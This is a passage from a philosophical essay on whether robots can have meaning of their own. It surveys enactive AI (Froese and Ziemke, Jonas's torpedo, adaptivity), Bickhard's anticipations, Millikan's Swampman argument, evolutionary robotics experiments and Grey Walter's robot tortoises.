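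The two sides may also disagree less than they seem to. Functionalists often suppose that their opponents believe in a special living substance. Steels, for example, answers Searle by pointing out that money stayed money when the euro replaced the franc, because money depends on agreements, not metal. But Maturana and Varela also define self-production by organisation, not by particular materials, so a functionalist could add it to the functions a system must perform. The disagreement would then be about which functions meaning requires.

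### What bodies do, and what they leave to reasoning

Like Clark, the roboticist Rolf Pfeifer was interested in how much a body can simplify control, but he drew a stronger conclusion. In *Robots as powerful allies for the study of embodied cognition*, Hoffmann and Pfeifer (2018) hold that the body is constitutive of any form of cognition. Their simplest example is Tad McGeer's passive walker, a pair of legs that walks down a gentle slope without motors, sensors or electronics. The length of its legs, its weight distribution and the shape of its feet are enough to make it walk. With a few motors and a reflex-like controller, such a walker can also cross level ground.

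Sensors can also simplify control. To a moving fly, nearby objects seem to sweep past faster at the side than in front. The facets of a housefly's eye are packed more densely in front, which compensates for the difference, so the same simple motion detectors work across the whole eye. Nicolas Franceschini and colleagues built a robot with such an eye, and it avoided obstacles with little computation.

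These cases show that a good body can replace computation, which fits Clark's view at least as well as Pfeifer's. If a spring can do what a program does, the reverse is presumably possible too, though often less efficient. When the passive walker falls over, only the people who wanted it to walk have reason to call that a failure.

Hoffmann and Pfeifer come closer to Ziemke's question with Puppy, a four-legged robot with motors in its hips and springy knees. They and their colleagues measured how well the current signal in one channel, such as a hip motor, predicts the next signal in another, such as a knee sensor. Under random motor commands, each motor mostly predicted the angle of its own hip. When Puppy ran or turned with a regular gait, the predictive links were stronger and formed a different pattern for each gait. Hoffmann and Pfeifer say that the gaits matter to the robot's functioning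 and can even be said to carry "value". But that value came from the researchers, who had obtained the gaits by optimising for speed or for turning.

In 2009 Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, argued that the emphasis on embodiment had held up progress in robotics. He accepted the truism that a robot needs a body to act in the world, but objected to the further claims that intelligence requires a particular type of body, or that all cognition consists of sensing and moving.

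Sloman (2011), in *Comments on "The Emulating Interview... with Rick Grush"*, gives the example of two gear wheels whose teeth mesh. A toddler who plays with them may discover that they always turn in opposite directions. An older child can understand that they must, because the teeth are rigid and cannot pass through each other. By the same reasoning, one can work out without trying it that three wheels, each meshed with the other two, won't turn at all. Sloman thought theories of embodied cognition might fit insects and microbes well, but left out reasoning about what is possible and what must happen. Most robot designers left it out too, so their robots couldn't work out what would have happened if they had acted differently.

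The gear wheels are a problem for anyone who thinks that all signs are "instructions to operate", as Thure von Uexküll put it, because a person can understand why the wheels jam without wanting to do anything with them. But Sloman objects to what such theories leave out, so one could agree with him that reasoning needs much more than a living body and still hold, with Ziemke, that it also needs a living body.

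### Who sets the standard of error

Anything that can mean something can also be mistaken. Someone who takes a cow for a horse in the fog has made a mistake, and an account of meaning has to explain why this is a mistake and not just another response to a shape. For most of the robots described here, the researchers decide what counts as a mistake. The hearer in the colour game is wrong when it points to a sample other than the topic, because the researchers defined the game that way. If someone changed the program so that failure strengthened a word and success weakened it, the agents would probably never agree on their words, but they would be no worse off.

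A T3 robot would give the functionalist a better answer, because it would correct itself. If it called a cow a horse, it would walk closer, see the horns and take back the word without help. A functionalist can say that this is all there is to recognising a mistake. A critic will ask why the second response counts as correcting the first, when both are just what the robot does with the input it has. Calling the second response true doesn't answer the critic, because a response can be true or false only if it is already about something.

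A standard that comes from outside may still be a system's own. A child who calls the grass blue is wrong because of how other people use the word. But a child who asks for the blue cup and gets the green one will usually object, and so has its own reason to learn what other people call blue. Functionalists still need to say what would give a robot a reason like this, other than a score someone else wrote into its program, or explain why the robot can make mistakes without such a reason.

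## The enactive view: meaning needs something at stake

Supporters of the enactive view hold that things have first-hand meaning for a system when its continued existence depends on how it responds to them. A hungry animal that mistakes a stone for an egg misses a meal, and an animal that makes enough such mistakes starves. Animals therefore have a reason to get things right that nobody programmed into them.

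Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) describe the living body as part of cognition itself, not just one of its causes. They understand this body "as an autonomous system", so its organisation is what matters, and an artefact with the right organisation could in principle qualify.

The meaning of "enactive" has narrowed since Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced the approach in *The Embodied Mind* in 1991. They called Brooks's robots an example of enactive AI. In *Enactive artificial intelligence* (2009), Froese and Ziemke think many researchers would no longer call them that, partly because the robots do not produce themselves or act to keep themselves in existence.

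### The torpedo and the organism

Froese and Ziemke accept that meaning requires a closed loop, in which a system's actions change what it senses next, but they deny that such a loop is enough. Their first example is a thermostat, which measures the temperature, turns on the heating if the room is too cold, and measures again. Stan Franklin had written that any autonomous agent, "be it a human or a thermostat", has a single overriding concern, which is what to do next. Froese and Ziemke reply that the thermostat's goal belongs to its designers.

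Froese and Ziemke think that a more elaborate controller has the same problem. Domenico Parisi described a robot with two extra inputs, one for hunger and one for thirst. These inputs influence what the robot does, but they regard talk of its desire to drink as metaphor at best. The labels prove nothing, since calling the inputs "red" and "green" wouldn't change the robot's behaviour, just as renaming an animal's hunger signals wouldn't change the animal's. The relevant difference is that the animal's body begins to break down if it doesn't act on those signals.

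Froese and Ziemke explain this difference using the philosopher Hans Jonas's comparison of organisms with target-seeking torpedoes. A torpedo can steer itself towards a ship, but it can also sit in storage for years and still be the same torpedo. An organism "has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence". Froese and Ziemke call the torpedo's way of existing "being by being" and the organism's "being by doing".

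The argument from life left open why a system that produces itself should have a point of view. Jonas's answer is that such a system could cease to exist at any moment, and only its own activity prevents this.

The answer is suggestive, but a candle flame also exists only while it sustains itself. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, yet hardly anyone thinks a draught means something to the flame. Jonas himself wrote that we "impute" concern to a thing that constantly regenerates itself, and Sharkey and Ziemke had warned against imputing likes and fears to robots. Froese and Ziemke concede that their claim doesn't follow by logical necessity and doesn't explain why being an organism feels like anything. They ask readers to judge it by how coherent a theory it makes possible.

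The argument gives Froese and Ziemke a reply to Hubert Dreyfus, who had declared embodied AI a failure. Dreyfus thought things could matter to a machine as they do to us only if its program contained a detailed model of a body and motives like ours, which nobody could write. Froese and Ziemke agree that nobody could write such a model, but propose looking instead for the conditions that give any organism a perspective and building something simple that meets them.

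### Better and worse

Self-production alone is not enough for this, because a cell either continues to produce itself or is dead. By that standard, every state short of death is equally good. Even death can't count as bad for the cell once it has happened, because the cell no longer exists. But a bacterium running out of food seems worse off than one with plenty, even while both are alive.

Paul Bourgine and John Stewart made a mathematical model of a bare self-producing system. It is a hollow sphere whose membrane consists of molecules of type C, and three processes keep it in existence:

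- **A + A → B.** Molecules of type A drift in from outside. The inner surface of the membrane causes pairs of them to combine into B, which can't pass through an intact membrane.
- **C → D.** Molecules in the membrane decay into D, which drifts away and leaves a hole.
- **B → C.** When a B molecule hits a hole, it attaches itself there and turns into C, which repairs the membrane.

The sphere survives small holes, though B may leak out through a large one. It does nothing about a shortage of A. Bourgine and Stewart concluded that one cannot meaningfully speak of sensation or action in such a system, so self-production is not sufficient for cognition.

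Di Paolo had proposed that adaptivity was what was missing. A system can continue to exist only within a certain range of states. It is adaptive if, in at least some circumstances, when it nears the edge of this range, it distinguishes changes that take it towards the edge from those that take it away. It must also slow or reverse the first kind before it crosses the edge.

Suppose a cell dies when its energy store falls below 10 units, and the store is now at 12. The cell is safe if the store is growing, but has two minutes left if it is shrinking by one unit a minute. A self-producing system without adaptivity carries on in the same way in both cases, while an adaptive cell might stop growing or swim somewhere else when its store shrinks. For the adaptive cell, two situations with the same amount of energy therefore differ, and one is worse than the other. To tell them apart, the cell only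 has to monitor how much effort it is making to compensate, according to Froese and Ziemke. It doesn't need any independent knowledge of its surroundings.

Adaptivity also explains why the candle flame doesn't qualify, since a flame does nothing to avoid going out when the wax runs low. Froese and Ziemke use the term "sense-making" for a system's evaluation of what happens to it in relation to its continued existence, and they identify sense-making with the continuous creation of an Umwelt.

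Adaptivity without self-production would be much easier to build, but Froese and Ziemke conclude that the limits a system must stay within have to come from its own way of existing. They consider a robot imagined by Bourgine and Stewart, who were willing to call it cognitive as long as it kept moving on a table without falling off. Froese and Ziemke add a rule that the robot must also stay on one half of the table. It would then stop being cognitive whenever it crossed the middle, although crossing matters only to the experimenter. The edge of the table is a less arbitrary limit, because a fall could break the robot. But the robot would last longest if it stood still, which the rules forbid.

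### How to design what nobody may impose

They turn these two conditions into principles for designers:

1. The system must be able to generate its own identity "at some level of description".
2. It must be able to actively regulate its interaction with its surroundings in relation to a limit of viability.

"Identity" in the first principle means what makes the system a distinct unit. Froese and Ziemke call a system *constitutively autonomous* if its processes depend on each other to keep going and together mark the system off from its surroundings. Autopoiesis is the chemical form of this autonomy. Varela defined autonomy more broadly, so that it could also apply to nervous systems, immune systems and even societies. Froese and Ziemke consider both principles necessary for sense-making but don't claim that the two are sufficient for a being with purposes, and they expect researchers to add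 more.

Researchers had already built simulated robots that met a weak version of the second principle, in which the designer sets the limit. Froese and Ziemke call the first principle the "hard problem of enactive AI". If a designer specifies what the system is, the system hasn't generated its own identity. Artificial evolution doesn't get around this, because it needs individuals to score and copy before it can start. Froese (2007), in *On the Role of AI in the Ongoing Paradigm Shift*, had pointed out that in evolutionary robotics the experimenter defines these individuals beforehand.

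Froese and Ziemke therefore want designers of enactive AI to create an environment in which an agent forms itself and then behaves in the desired way. They call this "second-order emergence", and they demand that the designer have no direct influence on the agent. In ordinary embodied AI, by contrast, the designer creates the agent so that useful behaviour emerges when it interacts with its environment.

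This demand goes further than Froese and Ziemke's principle, which is about what the system can do, not how it began. A cell that chemists designed and built could still satisfy the principle. Froese and Ziemke have good reason to expect direct design to be difficult, but they haven't shown that it must fail.

The phrase "at some level of description" causes a different problem. In chemistry, a membrane helps to show where a self-producing system begins and ends, but Froese and Ziemke admit that nobody yet knew how to recognise an autonomous system in a more abstract domain, such as the pattern of activity that links a robot with its surroundings. Engineers therefore could not tell whether they had built one. Researchers also disagreed about whether a computer simulation of a self-producing system would itself be one, and Froese and Ziemke treat such simulations only as models.

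They wrote in 2009 that no one had built an artificial system that fully met both principles. They suggested that Brooks had been too ambitious in starting with insects, and that researchers should first try to understand bacteria. Others have kept the general aim without insisting on self-production. Sims (2022), in *Self-Concern Across Scales*, argues that basic intelligence rests on "self-concern", a system's tendency to bring about states that let it keep maintaining itself, and that machines could perhaps have something like it. *Mind the matter* (2022) supports Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio's proposal to make robots vulnerable on purpose.

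### From self-production to bodily regulation

Ziemke had meanwhile been working on a part of the problem that was easier for engineers to approach. Baxter (2008) summarises Ziemke's paper *On the role of emotion in biological and robotic autonomy* in a blog post of the same name. According to the post, Ziemke thought roboticists had connected cognition to the body's sensors and motors but had left out the rest of the body. An animal's sensing and movement also serve homeostasis, the regulation that keeps things like body temperature within safe bounds. Ziemke wanted robot models to include a counterpart, such as a battery level that the robot has to keep within range by changing its behaviour.

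Ziemke draws on the neuroscientist Damasio, who understands emotion as a set of levels of automatic bodily regulation, from metabolism through drives to feelings such as anger. When someone misses lunch, the body releases stored sugar, and the person feels hungry and may become irritable. Many robots already had "emotions" or "value systems", but Ziemke objects that these were usually variables added by a designer, with no connection to keeping a body going. He and Froese made a similar objection to Parisi's hungry robot.

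Later work develops this idea. Vernon, Lowe, Thill and Ziemke (2015), in *Embodied cognition and circular causality*, describe the basic mechanism of homeostasis, in which a system measures how far a variable is from its desired value, the setpoint, and uses the difference to correct it. They suggest that an agent's autonomy comes from a hierarchy of such processes. Colombetti (2013), in *Enaction, Sense-Making and Emotion*, treats sense-making as both cognitive and emotional, and criticises emotion researchers for treating the evaluation of a situation as too intellectual a process. The subtitle of Ziemke's *The body of knowledge* (2016) refers to "the role of the living body in grounding embodied cognition". In 1997 he had discussed grounding mainly as how agents and environments come to fit each other.

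This shift makes the account more useful to researchers, because a robot is either alive or not, but it can have more or less bodily regulation, and experiments can test what each addition does. According to Baxter's summary, Ziemke also acknowledged that self-production might not be sufficient for cognition, and that nobody had established that a self or consciousness requires it. Researchers could use robots as models of autonomy without settling these questions.

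The shift does less to answer the question about meaning. A thermostat also regulates a variable, and a robot with a flat battery can wait undamaged until someone charges it. Regulation gives a system something at stake only if the system would fall apart without it, which is Jonas's condition again.

### Mistakes that a robot can notice

The psychologist and philosopher Mark Bickhard agrees with the enactivists that meaning has to be meaning for the system itself, but he uses a different test. In *Robots and Representations*, he argues that a state represents something for a system only if the system can detect when the representation is wrong.

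He thinks a robot can do this if it anticipates the results of its actions. Suppose the robot among the boxes has a routine for turning left, and its program links this routine to the internal state that should follow, a reading of free space. If the robot turns left and another box is there, the expected state doesn't occur, and the robot can register the mismatch without an observer. In effect, it had treated its surroundings as the kind of place where a left turn leads to free space, and this was false.

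The link doesn't have to represent anything. It can consist of one pointer to the routine and another to a place in memory that will contain a 1 if the expected state occurs. Bickhard uses this to avoid explaining representation by something that already represents. He also objects to theories on which an inner state represents whatever it corresponds to. On these theories, a representation exists only when the correspondence does, and is then correct, so they have trouble explaining how a representation could be false.

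More complex representations would be webs of anticipations. A child can look at a toy block, chew it, throw it or turn it over, and most of these actions leave the others available. Bickhard suggests that for an infant the block is no more than this stable set of possibilities. Uexküll's tick relates to a mammal in much the same way.

Bickhard attributes this kind of representation to "moderately complex robots", and in this paper he doesn't require that they maintain themselves. The robot among the boxes could therefore make a mistake and notice it even with nothing to lose. He also says that anticipations help a system choose. For example, a frog that sees both a fly and the shadow of a hawk can compare the expected results of eating and jumping, and prioritize whichever matters more relative to its current setpoints. A frog's setpoints relate to its survival. A robot's usually come from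 its designer, so Ziemke could accept that the robot detects its own errors and still deny that they matter to it.

### Value from life and value from culture

Jordan Zlatev, whose view is closer to Ziemke's, defines meaning in *A hierarchy of meaning systems based on value* as a relationship between an individual and its environment. Something in the environment has meaning for an individual if it has positive or negative value for that individual. This value first comes from how the thing affects the survival of the individual and its kin, so sunlight is literally meaningful to a plant.

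Culture adds further kinds of value. Zlatev distinguishes four levels of meaning, each including the ones before it. Bacteria and plants respond to fixed cues, while most animals with a central nervous system also learn associations. Apes that grow up with people, and children from about nine months, can share conventional signs such as gestures. Symbolic language comes last, at around 18 months in children. A handshake has value because of its place in social life, which survival alone can't explain. Cultural values can even work against survival, as in Zlatev's example of suicide sects.

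If human meaning needs culture on top of biological value, the childlike robot that Ziemke imagined in 2002 will need values that help to preserve it, not just schooling. Zlatev dismisses the word games of Steels and Vogt for a similar reason, since the researchers had fixed the robots' goals and the criteria for success before the experiment.

Ziemke and Zlatev both connect meaning with self-preservation, but they disagree about what can have meaning. For Ziemke, the robot lacks meaning because it consists of dead hardware and computer programs, and he doubted that humanoids with such poorly integrated bodies would even behave like people. Zlatev does not require a physical body for the simpler kinds of meaning. He finds it easier to attribute values of their own to simulated creatures living under natural selection than to the robots of the time, because survival is the basic value in the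 creatures' world.

Zlatev is not quite consistent about this. He says that Kismet, an MIT robot that reacted to people and toys according to built-in motivations, "arguably takes the step into meaning". He also concludes that an artificial system has meaning of its own only to the degree that its values help to preserve it. But Kismet's motivations made it responsive to whatever currently interested it, and he gives no reason to think that being ignored would have harmed it.

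### From better and worse to true and false

Ziemke wrote in 2002 that self-producing systems have a natural kind of "intentionality or aboutness", because they are concerned with taking in and getting rid of material to survive. Critics can ask how survival could produce aboutness, since whether a belief or sentence is true is a different standard from whether things go well or badly for an organism. A rabbit that runs from every rustle is usually wrong about there being a fox, but it may live longer than a rabbit with more accurate expectations.

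It is also hard to say what a simple organism would be right or wrong about. Some bacteria swim towards chemicals that resemble a nutrient but are useless to them. The signal inside such a bacterium is false if it means "food this way" but true if it means "this chemical this way". The enactivist can fairly say that the first reading is better, since the bacterium swims towards such chemicals only because they are usually food. But the bacterium can register only that its energy is falling, so it can detect that things are going badly but not that a particular signal was false.

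Bickhard's anticipations would help here. If an organism expects its energy to rise when it swims in a certain direction and its energy falls instead, the expectation was wrong, and the mistake matters to the organism. Combining the two accounts gives both a standard of truth and a reason to care about it, which neither account provides alone. But it isn't clear that bacteria anticipate anything, so on the combined account meaning might begin with somewhat more complicated creatures than Ziemke supposes.

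Froese and Ziemke would probably reject the demand for true or false content at this level. They say that cognition is about things because an organism's own activity gives significance to what it encounters, not because inner content matches an independent reality. They accept that enactivists still have to show how objective thought could develop from this. Hooijmans and Keijzer suggest that biology should explain how agents come to exist, while a separate study of communication deals with the symbols agents use with each other. On this view, a bacterium can have needs without containing anything like a sentence. But Harnad's problem was about words such as "horse", and an organism's need to stay alive doesn't explain how such a word can be true of an animal that the speaker doesn't eat, ride or fear.

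## Does it matter how a system came about?

Every known organism descends from earlier organisms and also produces and maintains itself, so Ziemke's arguments from history and from life lead to the same conclusion about all of them. He wrote in 2003 that living bodies are "necessarily historically embodied". To find out whether meaning needs a past, or only the structure a past leaves behind, one has to imagine systems that are alive but have no history, or have a history but aren't alive.

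### A cell without ancestors and a program with many

A cell that chemists assemble in a laboratory is alive but has no history, unless they copy its genes from a bacterium, because copied genes have a history of their own. Suppose the chemists design every gene themselves, including one for a receptor that makes the cell swim towards sugar. The cell uses the sugar to rebuild itself and falls apart without it. The argument from life implies that sugar can mean something to this cell from its first minute, while the argument from history implies that it can't yet, because the chemists chose the receptor much as an engineer chooses sonar for a robot.

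If the cell divides, its descendants compete for sugar, and mutants with a broken receptor starve. After a thousand generations the receptor is still exactly as the chemists designed it, but selection by the environment has helped to keep it that way, so by the argument from history it should now count as the cells' own. Yet the latest cell and the first might be identical, molecule for molecule. Ziemke doesn't say how long a history a system needs, and it is hard to see what sugar could mean to the thousandth generation that it didn't mean to the first.

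Ziemke and Sharkey say that an organism's initial fit with its environment comes from the circumstances of its reproduction. That is normally true, but the chemists' cell fits its sugar solution just as well for a different reason.

The opposite case is a program that copies itself inside a computer's memory. Copying sometimes introduces errors, and programs that copy themselves faster fill more of the memory. Nobody scores the programs, but they eventually contain routines that no one designed, such as one that finds free memory. These programs could count as embodied under Riegler's definition, and Ziemke accepts that historical embodiment doesn't require a physical body. They don't qualify under the argument from life, because they make other programs like themselves but don't continually rebuild their own parts, and one of them could sit on a disk for years unharmed.

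Most evolved programs have a less independent past than this. Riegler describes a "PacMan syndrome" in artificial life research, in which simulated creatures deal with things that the programmer has already defined as "food" or "enemy". He points out that real predators aren't labelled. An animal's ancestors had to come to treat something as food or as a danger, and Riegler thinks a cognitive system's goals have to build up in this way, over its own development and that of its lineage.

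### Davidson's Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and no one can tell the difference. But Davidson thought Swampman couldn't recognise Davidson's friends, because he had never met them, and did not see how Swampman could mean anything by the sounds he makes.

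Swampman has all the structure that Davidson's past produced, but did not live through that past. The philosopher Ruth Millikan had described a similar double in 1984, and *On Swampkinds* (Millikan, 1996) explains how her reasons differed from Davidson's. Davidson was concerned that Swampman had no personal history of dealing with the world, while Millikan was more concerned that her double had no evolutionary history. For that reason, she denied that it had any ideas, beliefs or hopes.

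The argument from life leads to a different answer. Swampman breathes, digests and heals, and he will go hungry if he has only wax fruit to eat. Food can therefore mean something to him if sugar can mean something to the chemists' cell.

Many philosophers find it very hard to believe that Swampman has no thoughts. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of colleagues who want a scientific account of the mind. Swampman was the most important reason they gave for rejecting theories like Millikan's. Her supporters can reply that they want to discover what thoughts really are, and that everyday judgement is a poor guide to this. People could recognise water, for example, long before anyone knew its chemistry. This reply is somewhat convincing for an example as far-fetched as Swampman, but less so for the cell, which chemists might one day make.

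Millikan takes seriously the possibility that the whole dispute is about words. William James told of a camping party that walked round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk kept its belly towards them, and then argued about whether they had gone round the squirrel. They had if going round it means being north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being behind it at some point. The two usually go together, so ordinary usage doesn't settle the odd case. Thinking of one's wife similarly involves an evolved brain, a past with her, a certain wiring in the head and an ability to respond to her. Swampman has the wiring and perhaps the ability, and one could just decide whether to call what he does "thinking".

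Millikan argues that Swampman's origin also matters to psychology. Psychologists can learn about people in general by studying a few, because people inherit their brains from a common stock. Swampman resembles other people only because he happens to resemble Davidson, so human ancestry doesn't explain what he is like, and human psychology doesn't cover him. This seems right, but it doesn't show that nothing means anything to him. An octopus isn't human either, and few people would conclude that it has no perceptions.

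### Functions that come from selection

Her better-known argument starts from biological functions. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Its function is to pump because pumping, unlike the noise, helped earlier animals survive and reproduce, which is why animals still have hearts. A heart too damaged to pump still has this function, because the function depends on what earlier hearts did. The damaged heart is therefore a defective heart rather than a different sort of object.

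Theories like Millikan's explain mistaken thoughts in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* discusses Fred Dretske's example of ocean bacteria that cannot tolerate oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that align them with the earth's magnetic field, which they follow down into mud with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. The bacteria seem to have made a mistake, but Dretske saw that one could also say the magnets are for following the local magnetic field, which they are still doing perfectly well.

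Millikan determines what the signal means by asking what the rest of the organism uses it for. The bacterium's ancestors survived by swimming where the magnets pointed, and this worked only when there was less oxygen in that direction. The signal therefore means something like "less oxygen this way", and near the bar magnet it is false. A bacterium that swims towards a useless chemical resembling a nutrient is wrong for the same reason. The need to stay alive does not by itself settle which of several things such a signal means.

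Swampman has no ancestors, so none of his organs has a function in this sense. Millikan says that if his brain would make good soup, then making soup is as much its function as thinking. The chemists' cell is in a similar position. Its receptor may have a function because the chemists intended it to do something, as a computer's trackpad does, but a theory that explains meaning by functions can't rely on functions that come from people's intentions.

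Millikan thus gives Ziemke a reason why the past should matter, which his own argument from history lacked. A state's history settles what the state is supposed to do, and so when it is wrong. But her theory doesn't require a system that produces itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the selection that gives a state its function must not depend on anyone's intentions, but it needn't be natural selection over evolutionary time. Various authors in this tradition also accept learning, conditioning or the spread of ideas through a culture, and training a neural network may count too. The self-copying program could then have a state that means "free memory here" and is sometimes false.

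The table shows which cases meet each requirement at the moment they first exist.

| Case | Past of mutual shaping (argument from history) | Self-production (argument from life) | Selected functions (Millikan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemists' cell with newly designed genes | No | Yes | No |
| Swampman | No | Yes | No |
| Self-copying program after many generations | Yes, if a physical body isn't required | No | Yes, if nobody's intentions guided the selection |
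| Robot with a designed body and program | No | No | Only those that depend on its designer |

### Could present abilities do the same work?

A functionalist will say that Swampman's present abilities determine what he is thinking about. He is disposed to have a certain thought when Davidson's wife walks in, and hardly ever when anyone else does, so the thought is about her. Millikan replies that nobody has explained which situations count in determining what a thought is about.

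To explain what Swampman's thoughts mean, the functionalist has to include situations that could have arisen but didn't, as well as those Swampman will actually meet. Swampman may think about the metal molybdenum and never come across any. He may also see his wife's sister Elise in the garden, take her for his wife and never find out. If everything that ever triggers his thought about his wife is part of its meaning, he hasn't made a mistake.

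Some of these cause trouble. Swampman's wife might have worn a disguise to fool him, or a woman in Australia who looks just like her might have lived next door. He would call a mechanical rabbit at Disneyland a rabbit. Counting only normal conditions would exclude such cases, but conditions are normal only for some group or individual, and Swampman belongs to no species and has never learned anything. For a real person, Millikan thinks, the history of the species and of the person's own learning determines which conditions are normal.

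Millikan makes a strong case about Davidson's wife but a weaker one about lunch. She says that without history there is no principled way to separate proper functioning from breakdown, but a living body seems to provide one, because some of what happens in it keeps it alive and some would kill it. Swampman's brain keeps him breathing, and destroying it would kill him. This is enough to say that he makes a mistake when he bites into wax fruit, but it doesn't settle whether he is thinking of the wife or of Elise.

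Any living thing may also have some history from the start. In the 1970s, Larry Wright proposed that Z is the function of X if Z is a result of X's being there, and X is there because it does Z. For example, a cell's membrane (X) holds the cell's contents together (Z), and it is there now because, a little earlier, it held together the reactions that renew it. On Wright's definition, the chemists' cell would have parts with functions within minutes, even without ancestors.

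The definition is too generous. If a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go, the definition implies that the function of his grip is to let the current through him. Wright later added that the result must be good in some sense. For a membrane, that could mean helping to keep the cell alive, but then the account depends on life as well as history. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* looks for a related compromise by tying content to structures "for whose continued presence" there is a cause of the kind that gives them functions. If such a cause can operate within one lifetime, Swampman could soon have thoughts despite having no ancestors.

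### Evolving controllers and bodies

In 1997 Ziemke objected that people had chosen the robots' sensors and control mechanisms. Researchers in evolutionary robotics were already using artificial evolution to make some of these choices.

For the robot that told paper triangles from rectangles, Husbands and colleagues let evolution determine both the network's layout and which pixels it used. According to Ziemke and Sharkey, the resulting networks had a simple structure but complicated internal feedback. The networks often relied on two pixels, which can't take in a whole triangle, so the robot must have used some simpler difference between the shapes, perhaps the slope of an edge as it moved past.

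Even if the robot's internal signal means something, it is unclear what. Philosophers have a similar disagreement about frogs, which catch flies by snapping at anything small, dark and moving. Millikan holds that what a signal means depends on how it is used. On her view, the frog's signal is about food and the robot's is about triangles, because evolution selected for reaching triangles. Karen Neander thinks it depends on what the senses can respond to. A frog's eyes can't register whether something is nutritious, so for her the frog sees only a small, dark, moving thing. By the same reasoning, the robot detects a pattern of light across two pixels.

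Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano evolved two robots against each other. This came closer to mutual shaping than the work with triangles, which did not change in response to the robots. The predator was a Khepera with a camera that let it see its prey from a distance. The prey had only short-range infrared sensors but could move faster. The researchers scored both by how long the predator took to touch the prey. Each improvement in one robot changed the problem for the other, much as bees and flowers changed each other. Quite elaborate ways of chasing and escaping evolved. Some predators watched how the prey was moving and struck only when they had a realistic chance of catching it.

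In these experiments people still built the bodies. Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller let the "eyes" evolve too, in simulated agents that chased and evaded each other on a flat surface. Pablo Funes and Jordan Pollack explained that it helps to evolve body and controller together because what a controller can learn depends on the body's sensors and motors, and a body is useful only if some controller can run it. Nobody had to decide where the eyes should go in Cliff and Miller's simulation, so part of Ziemke's complaint about sonar doesn't apply to it, although the agents existed entirely in a computer.

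Hod Lipson and Pollack returned to physical robots in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms* (2000). They evolved bodies made of bars and motors, along with the networks that drove them, and favoured designs that travelled farther in simulation. A machine then printed some of the successful designs in plastic, and people added the motors. Ziemke cited this work in 2003 as evidence that robot bodies could evolve "centrifugally over generations in some sense". The qualification "in some sense" is fair, because the printed robot's ancestors had moved only across a simulated floor, which did not change in response to them, and the finished robot did not grow or repair itself.

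### Who decides what counts as success

In all four experiments the researchers decided what the robots had to achieve but left much of the rest open. Husbands's robot recognised its targets using two pixels without being told to, but the researchers had decided that triangles mattered. On a theory that excludes functions based on intentions, that decision makes it doubtful that the robot's signals have a meaning independent of the researchers.

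Artificial evolution can work without a score. Valentino Braitenberg imagined robots driving about on a table. Some fall off. At about the same rate, someone picks up one of the remaining robots at random, copies it with small errors and puts both back. The robots that stay on the table longest are the most likely to be copied. After many rounds, most of them might have a routine that detects the edge and turns them round. A person still does the copying but doesn't choose robots for having this routine, so the case for saying that the routine has a function of its own is much stronger than it is when robots are scored on reaching triangles.

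A standard set by people may also do less damage than Ziemke supposes. Shepherds have long chosen which sheepdogs to breed by how well they work, yet a stray sheep still means something to the dog that runs after it, presumably because the dog also has wants and needs that no breeder gave it. If so, the trouble with the robots is more that they had no such wants and needs than that people scored them.

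Natural selection alone doesn't make things matter to an organism, because it favours whatever leaves descendants, whether or not it is good for the individual. A Pacific salmon swims upriver, spawns and dies. The smells that guide it have a clear function on Millikan's theory, although following them does nothing to keep the salmon alive. The same goes for the cricket that approaches a mate, which is an awkward example for an account based on self-production. History is therefore still useful to Ziemke's account, even if life is what makes things matter to an organism in the first place.

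But he can't derive the second of these from the first. The chemists' cell depends on sugar when it has almost no history. A robot from the ten-thousandth round on Braitenberg's table has a long history, but it could still mistake a dark stripe for the edge, or miss the edge and fall, and if it landed on a carpet it would be in the same condition as before.

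## Can a machine have needs of its own?

Since the late 1940s, researchers have built robots that can run out of power, lose their internal balance or starve the bacteria that power them. Whether such a robot has needs of its own depends on who set the limit it must stay within, what it loses by crossing that limit, and whether it produces its own parts.

### Elsie and the hutch

By December 1949, William Grey Walter, who studied the electrical activity of the brain at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol, was showing two robot tortoises, Elmer and Elsie, to the press. In *The Design of M. Speculatrix*, Walter (1953) presented the tortoise as a model of elementary reflexes. It had two receptors, two motors, and two vacuum tubes in place of nerve cells. One receptor was a touch switch, and the other was a photocell that always pointed the same way as the single front wheel. In the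 dark, a motor kept turning both, so the tortoise looped across the floor while it scanned the room. Moderate light stopped the turning, and the tortoise drove more or less towards the lamp. Bright light started the turning again at half speed, and the tortoise veered away.

Walter put a 20-watt lamp and a battery charger in the tortoises' hutch. Holland's *The first biologically inspired robots* explains how this was supposed to work. When the battery was full, the lamp was too bright and the tortoise stayed out. As the battery ran down, the tortoise's amplifiers grew weaker, so the same lamp acted like a moderate light and the tortoise drove in. The charger kept it from moving until the battery was full, and then the lamp repelled it again.

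Long-exposure photographs show that Elsie could get into the hutch, but Holland found no record that the whole cycle ever succeeded. In a BBC film from about 1950, Elsie heads straight for the charger, almost certainly because someone had disabled the steering. Walter expected that most of the tortoises, if left alone, would run out of power on the way. The lamp eventually set fire to the hutch, and nobody fitted a charger to the new one.

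Ziemke and Sharkey put the word "hunger" in quotation marks when describing the tortoises, but the design does resemble hunger in one way. A shortage changed what attracted the tortoise, and if all went well, this led it to something that ended the shortage. The tortoise had no gauge for its charge, and with a low battery it would have approached a similar lamp on a desk just as readily. Following the wrong cue doesn't rule out hunger, though, since hungry people can bite into wax fruit.

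More importantly, an organism dies when its energy runs out, but a tortoise can stand without power for years and still be the same tortoise, like the torpedo that Jonas compared with organisms. Two tortoises from a batch that Walter's institute made in 1951 ended up on display in museums in London and Boston. Walter traced the idea for the tortoise to a wartime conversation with the psychologist Kenneth Craik, when both were thinking about weapons that seek a target. On Jonas's view, exploring wouldn't make the tortoise an animal, whereas Walter thought that a second photocell would make it a better "self-directing missile" but a worse "animal", because it would no longer explore.

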